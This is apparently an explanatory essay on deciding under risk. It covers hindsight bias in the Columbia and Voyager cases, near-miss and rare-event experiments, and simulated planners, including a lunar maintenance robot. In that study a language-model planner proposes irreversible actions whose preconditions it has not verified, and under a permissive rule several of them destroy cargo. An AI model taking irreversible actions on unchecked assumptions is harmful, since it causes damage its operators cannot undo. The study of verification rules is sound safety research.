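Columbia had already broken up when the Board described earlier foam and debris strikes as "strong signals", and knowing the outcome can make a warning look clearer than it was. A useful check is whether anyone made the same criticism before the accident.

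NASA's decision not to seek images fails this test badly. Engineers asked for images three times during the flight, and Rocha wrote but never sent an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". Ham herself wrote on January 21 that the case for flying after the October foam loss was "lousy". Faulting managers for not knowing there was a hole in the wing would be much less fair, since the engineers who had studied the strike did not believe there was one.

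Hindsight can also make a risky decision look better than it was. Barber called the Voyager 1 repair a "miracle save". If the thrusters had fired too early and exploded, people might have compared the repair to the Viking 1 update, although the engineers' reasoning would have been the same. A fair judgement depends on the probabilities the engineers could have defended beforehand and the alternatives they had.

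Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often such decisions go wrong. Foam came off the left ramp on seven known flights and destroyed the Shuttle on only one of them, so studying Columbia alone would make this kind of foam loss look far deadlier than it was. Seven cases are too few for a precise rate, and there may have been others, because 41 flights had no suitable pictures.

The available pictures can also create false patterns. The Board was at first puzzled that five of the seven known losses happened on Columbia's flights. But NASA had pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights and only 14 of Discovery's 30, and the Board concluded that this difference probably caused the pattern. The difference explains part of the pattern. If every orbiter was equally likely to lose foam, the chance of finding at least five of the seven losses on Columbia's flights is about 1 per cent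 counting all flights, and about 5 per cent counting only flights with pictures.

Writers who want to illustrate a danger choose cases that ended badly. The other spacecraft in the *Irretrievability* essay is Mars Observer, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. The probe's operators can learn from this case that their twenty checks might also miss a slow leak, but they can't learn how common such leaks are.

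To estimate that, researchers would need a list of every fault that operators found and left alone, including the harmless ones, and a record of every attempted repair and what happened after it. Harmless faults rarely make the news, and a spacecraft that stops transmitting may leave too little evidence to identify the cause.

The Board recommended that NASA photograph every Shuttle in orbit as a standard requirement. Managers would no longer have to decide which foam strikes were worrying enough to justify requesting pictures.

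## Experiments with people and with automated planners

As shuttles kept returning safely after foam strikes, NASA's managers worried less about foam. Accident investigators cannot tell how much the safe returns contributed to that change, because so much else about the programme also changed. In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same decision and tell only one group about earlier near misses. They can also run an automated planner through the same fault thousands of times under different rules.

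### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in failure but did not, partly by luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first tested how people judge the person responsible for one. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Their ratings were similar after a near miss and a success, but significantly different after a failure. Luck was part of the difference between the near miss and the failure, so the participants were partly rating the manager's luck.

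In a second set of studies, participants themselves chose how much risk to take. In one, they planned the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover and could consult estimates of the damage to its wheels. Two groups read the same failure data, but one also read a final paragraph about near misses, according to Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement. People in that group were more likely to choose the riskier option.

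They might have been learning from the record, since a safe outcome is some evidence that a risk is low. But when there is already plenty of data, a few safe outcomes justify only a small change in the estimate. Suppose 30 of 100 earlier drives damaged a rover, and then three more drives go well. The damage rate falls from 30 per cent to 30 in 103, or 29 per cent. If the record had been 3 in 10, the same three drives would lower the rate to 3 in 13, or 23 per cent.

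Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss made the situation feel less dangerous to people without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They suggest that people calculate statistical risk by applying rules to numbers, but that a feeling of risk comes from association, and a near miss adds another memory of things turning out well. Someone can therefore state the same failure probability as before and still take a bigger gamble.

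The probe's operators make the opposite mistake of following the rule exactly but using the wrong probability. If Dillon and Tinsley are right, correcting that probability would do little to help people who have survived a near miss. Agreeing on a repair threshold before the mission might help them more, because they would have to compare their stated probability with a fixed figure.

Later studies found the same effect with natural hazards. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that both risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes if they had experienced a near miss. In ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), the researchers say that people who escaped damage by chance make decisions as though the situation were less risky.

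*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that a near miss affects people's risk decisions differently depending on how they interpret it. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), links riskier choices to seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened may become more careful. The 1988 debris strike that knocked a tile off the space shuttle Atlantis can be seen either way.

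These experiments are good evidence that near-miss information can change a choice, because the researchers controlled what each group knew. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a real emergency, because the students running the rover received payoffs but could not lose a real spacecraft.

Evidence from real decisions is mixed. PreventionWeb describes research on people in South Carolina who evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which then missed the state. When Hurricane Fran threatened later, the unnecessary evacuation was only a minor factor in their decisions about whether to leave. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) summarises a study of two decades of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed flights. NASA was less likely to report near misses as near misses when it put less emphasis on safety. This suggests that an organisation may fail to recognise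 a near miss. The experiments cannot test this because the researchers tell participants what happened.

### Rare events learned from experience

People can also underestimate a risk because they have never seen the bad outcome. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them. The second group could sample results from two options as often as they liked, at no cost, before making one choice that counted.

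One of the six problems has the same form as a repair decision. Participants could accept a certain loss of 3 points or a 1 in 10 chance of losing 32. The threshold is 3/32, or about 0.094, which is just below 1 in 10, so the certain loss is slightly better on average. Among those who read the odds, 64 per cent chose it, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned by sampling. Each figure comes from only 25 people, but the other problems showed the same pattern. People who learned by sampling chose as though rare outcomes were less likely than they were.

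The main reason is that they sampled too little. They typically drew about 15 results, seven or eight from each option. The chance of drawing seven results from the risky option without a loss is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, so many people had probably never seen the loss when they chose. If everyone had drawn seven results from the risky option and then picked the option that had lost less, 48 per cent would have gambled, but 72 per cent did. Some people drew fewer than seven, which would explain part of the difference.

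A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between the choices people make after reading the odds and those they make after experiencing them. Some difference remained even when the samples matched the true odds almost exactly, so people also seem to weigh a probability differently when they have learned it from experience.

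Small samples are even less likely to include rarer events. An engineer who has worked with 100 valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, has a 90 per cent chance of never having seen one fail, although the risk is exactly at the probe's repair threshold. Participants in the laboratory could have corrected their mistake by sampling for longer, but the engineer would need to observe thousands of valves.

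These experiments are harder to apply to the probe's operators, who have read a figure of one in a million but have also watched the valve pass twenty checks. The rarest outcome in Hertwig's problems had a probability of 1 in 40, so the results do not show how people respond to risks as small as one in a million.

### Identifying the fault or making it irrelevant

An automated planner can use a limited budget badly even though it has no feelings of safety. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a mine rescue robot with 14 per cent of its battery left, whose sensors suggest either a methane leak or a fire. The robot can use 6 per cent of the battery to find out which it is, or the same amount to open ventilation doors, which would let it leave by the main shaft in either case. It does not have enough battery to do both and still reach the surface.

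Guo and Wang call the second option homogenising, which means reaching a state where one recovery plan works for all the remaining faults. Juno's team did something similar by keeping the spacecraft in its longer orbit, where the condition of the faulty valves no longer mattered.

Guo and Wang prove a lower bound on the evidence a planner needs. Let δ be the highest acceptable probability of failure, and g the probability of stopping in a state where two possible faults share an acceptable plan. The planner must collect evidence that distinguishes the two faults with an expected relative entropy of at least

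kl(1 − δ − g, δ), where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

The bound falls to zero once g reaches 1 − 2δ. For the probe, the two "faults" are the hypotheses that the valve is sound and that it is defective. One independent check on a sound valve provides 0.335 nats on average, which gives these minimum numbers of checks.

| Probability of reaching a shared plan, g | Average checks needed if δ is 0.1 | Average checks needed if δ is 0.001 |
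|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 20.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.6 |

Twenty checks that provide only as much information as five would therefore be too few to choose reliably at δ = 0.001. A plan that works with either kind of valve, such as a route that needs less cooling, could make up for the missing evidence. The bound is a minimum, so meeting it does not guarantee a correct decision.

To test the idea, Guo and Wang built a planner that keeps a list of the faults still consistent with the evidence. It looks several steps ahead and rejects any plan that it estimates has more than a 10 per cent chance of failing under any fault on the list. From the remaining plans, it picks the one most likely to succeed under the worst fault. They tried it in two simulations, one with a hidden fault in a network of computer services and one with a damaged robot crossing a grid. Each simulation had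 a version in which resources could suddenly drop.

They compared it with six other methods: one that used a fallback plan immediately, two that concentrated on diagnosis, a minimax planner, a planner with risk limits at every step, and one that combined success and failure in a single score. They disqualified any method that exceeded the 10 per cent limit for its worst fault.

The new planner did best among the remaining methods in all four settings. In three of them, it beat the minimax planner by 0.16 to 0.35 on a score based on success against the worst fault. In the fourth, it led the planner with step-by-step limits by only 0.007. The single-score method had the highest score of all in one setting, 0.91, but failed 32 per cent of the time against its worst fault. The two diagnostic methods failed 25 to 40 per cent of the time when resources could suddenly drop, because they had used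 up the resources they needed to recover.

A control experiment supports Guo and Wang's explanation. Removing the homogenising actions lowered the new planner's score by 0.12 to 0.34. Replacing them with actions that cost the same but did not make the faults share a plan lowered it by exactly the same amount. The benefit therefore came from making diagnosis unnecessary, not from having more actions to choose from.

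The simulations provide less evidence about very small risks, since a 10 per cent limit is a hundred times the valve's repair threshold. Guo and Wang also gave the planner a complete list of possible faults and a fixed set of recovery plans. If the real fault is missing from the list, staying within the limit for every listed fault does not protect against it. Homogenising might still help, because a plan that works for many different faults may also work for an unlisted one, but the simulations included no such fault.

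### Re-checking a belief before acting on it

A robot can also start with a correct belief that later becomes false. *AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot that measures how full several cups are and then pours from one to another. During the task, the cups may change places, the water level may rise, or a sensor may drift. After an alarm, which may be false, the robot can carry on, measure again, or undo some of its actions.

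In the simplest case, where a new measurement settles the question and undoing the actions costs less than leaving a mistake uncorrected, measuring first is better than undoing them immediately if

cost of measuring < (1 − q) × cost of undoing

where q is the probability that the belief is wrong. If undoing the actions costs 10 units and q is 0.3, a measurement is worthwhile at any cost below 7. The reasoning is the same as for inspecting the valve before an unnecessary repair.

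Liu and colleagues compared five methods in the same 32 scenarios. The loss combines the time spent and penalties for mistakes left uncorrected.

| Method | Complete recoveries out of 32 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| AquaMend | 28 | 71.4 |
| Decision-theoretic troubleshooting | 25 | 72.1 |
| Restarting the task | 24 | 91.0 |
| AquaMend with a cruder record of which actions depend on which beliefs | 22 | 76.4 |
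| AquaMend without extra measurements | 21 | 84.3 |

Only the difference in loss between AquaMend and restarting was statistically significant, so the older troubleshooting approach may be as good as AquaMend. An earlier, simpler simulation with 6,100 episodes provides stronger evidence for extra measurements, since removing them reduced the success rate from 90 to 21 per cent.

The results were very different once the robot could have taken an irreversible action. In 1,200 such episodes, AquaMend succeeded half the time, as did a method with advance information about which beliefs were wrong. That information reduced the average loss from 2.73 to 1.12 but did not raise the success rate, because some mistakes could no longer be undone.

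Another test shows how a planner can reject useful measurements by considering them one at a time. One of several beliefs was wrong, and each measurement could check only one belief. With three beliefs to check, AquaMend succeeded 80 per cent of the time. With four or more, it never succeeded, because no single measurement seemed worthwhile. A planner that evaluated the whole series of measurements found the mistake every time, although with six beliefs this reduced the expected loss only from 4.00 to 3.75.

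The probe's operators could undervalue a series of inspections in the same way. But looking further ahead would not correct their posterior, which makes even a perfect inspection seem almost worthless.

### Verifying before an irreversible action

Operators could avoid that problem with a rule that does not use the probability. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests such a rule on a simulated robot that maintains a base near the Moon's south pole. The robot classes each relevant fact as true, false or unknown. A fact that is almost certainly true still counts as unknown until a measurement confirms it.

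In one mission, a power unit has shut down because a module inside it has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare is faulty too. The only working modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector, so the robot needs permission from Earth. Permission takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

The robot has two irreversible actions: removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo, which then locks in place. Every action has preconditions, such as an empty stand for the cargo. Taking an irreversible action is hazardous when a precondition is false. Huang and colleagues compared three rules for when the robot may act. The hazard figures come from simplified trials with accurate sensors, and the other results come from 27 detailed simulations of each rule on nine missions.

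| Rule | Trials with a hazardous action | Successful missions out of 27 | Median mission time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify every precondition of every action | None | 25 | 1,098 seconds |
| Act unless a precondition is known to be false | About 7 per cent | 24 | 801 seconds |
| Verify preconditions only for irreversible actions | None | 25 | 991 seconds |

They recommend the last of these, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning. The robot loses some time if it wrongly assumes that a spare is on a shelf, but it causes damage it cannot repair if it wrongly assumes that it may remove a live module.

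The recommended rule caused no hazardous actions in 21,000 simplified trials. Huang and colleagues had already proved that it could not cause any if the sensors were accurate and the model of the robot's actions was correct, so these trials mainly confirm that the software follows the rule. The detailed simulations, in which the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planned the missions, are more informative about how often the rule is needed. In 58 runs, the rule blocked all 23 irreversible actions with an unknown precondition, of which the language model proposed 19 and the researchers inserted four.

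Under the rule that allows unverified actions, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals in 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. In six cases, it handed over cargo at an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot could not retrieve it. The other 13 were safe, although the robot had not established that beforehand. Someone who looked only at the outcomes would count those 13 as successes, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did with near misses.

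Most hazardous actions in the simplified trials came from missing rather than wrong information. Huang and colleagues examined 2,033 trials in which the permissive rule led to a hazardous action. In 1,405 of them, the robot had never checked the false precondition, and in 616 it had checked but got an unclear result. A false entry in the inventory caused the other 12.

Verification was usually quick. Before 17 of 19 irreversible actions, the recommended rule required the robot only to read a serial number, which took 5.7 seconds. But a check could take much longer if the robot left it too late. On one delivery, the robot had already picked up an item when it needed to read the label, so it had to put the item back, read the label and pick the item up again. The median mission took 1,177 seconds, compared with 412 seconds under the permissive rule.

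The robot could also lose the chance to check by waiting too long. In one version of the power-unit mission, it had to request permission from Earth within 616.5 seconds for the answer to arrive in time. In two of the three runs, it asked early enough and completed the repair. In the third, the planner proposed sending the request at 723.5 seconds, which was too late, so the robot stopped without removing a module.

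Verifying everything sometimes left the robot stuck. It needed an empty gripper to read a label, but under the strictest rule it could not put an item down until it had verified that the space was free. When each check required the other to be done first, it could do neither. Too much caution about reversible actions can therefore prevent the checks that an irreversible action requires.

The recommended rule would require the probe's operators to check the valve's condition before the manoeuvre, however low its calculated failure probability, so they could no longer use a doubtful posterior to reject the inspection. But the rule ignores how likely a check is to find anything, so on a probe with 10,000 similar parts it could require 10,000 inspections. It worked well for the lunar robot partly because there were only two kinds of irreversible action and most checks took a few seconds.

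The rule also accepts a conclusive measurement as true, so a single passing reading from a stuck sensor could satisfy it. In simplified trials with unreliable sensors, the recommended rule led to no hazardous actions when up to 2 per cent of readings were wrong, 2 per 1,000 trials when 5 per cent were wrong, and 4 per 1,000 when 10 per cent were wrong. But the errors were independent, so the trials did not include a sensor that repeats the same error.

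Researchers usually give a simulated planner a list of every possible fault, which removes the hardest part of a real diagnosis. Huang and colleagues partly avoided this in six missions, where the formal model of the base did not include the cause of the fault and the language model had to work out what was wrong. The language model completed all 18 runs of these missions under the recommended rule. Two conventional systems with procedures written in advance completed none of the seven missions that involved an unexpected fault or obstacle. After engineers diagnosed the problems and revised the procedures, the systems tried six of the missions again. One system completed four and the other completed all six.

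The robot had a complete list of the preconditions for its irreversible actions, and the safety proof depends on that completeness. Suppose that removing a module was also dangerous in extreme cold, but nobody had listed temperature as a precondition. The language model might take the cold into account and propose a different action. If it did not, the robot would verify every listed precondition and remove the module despite the cold.
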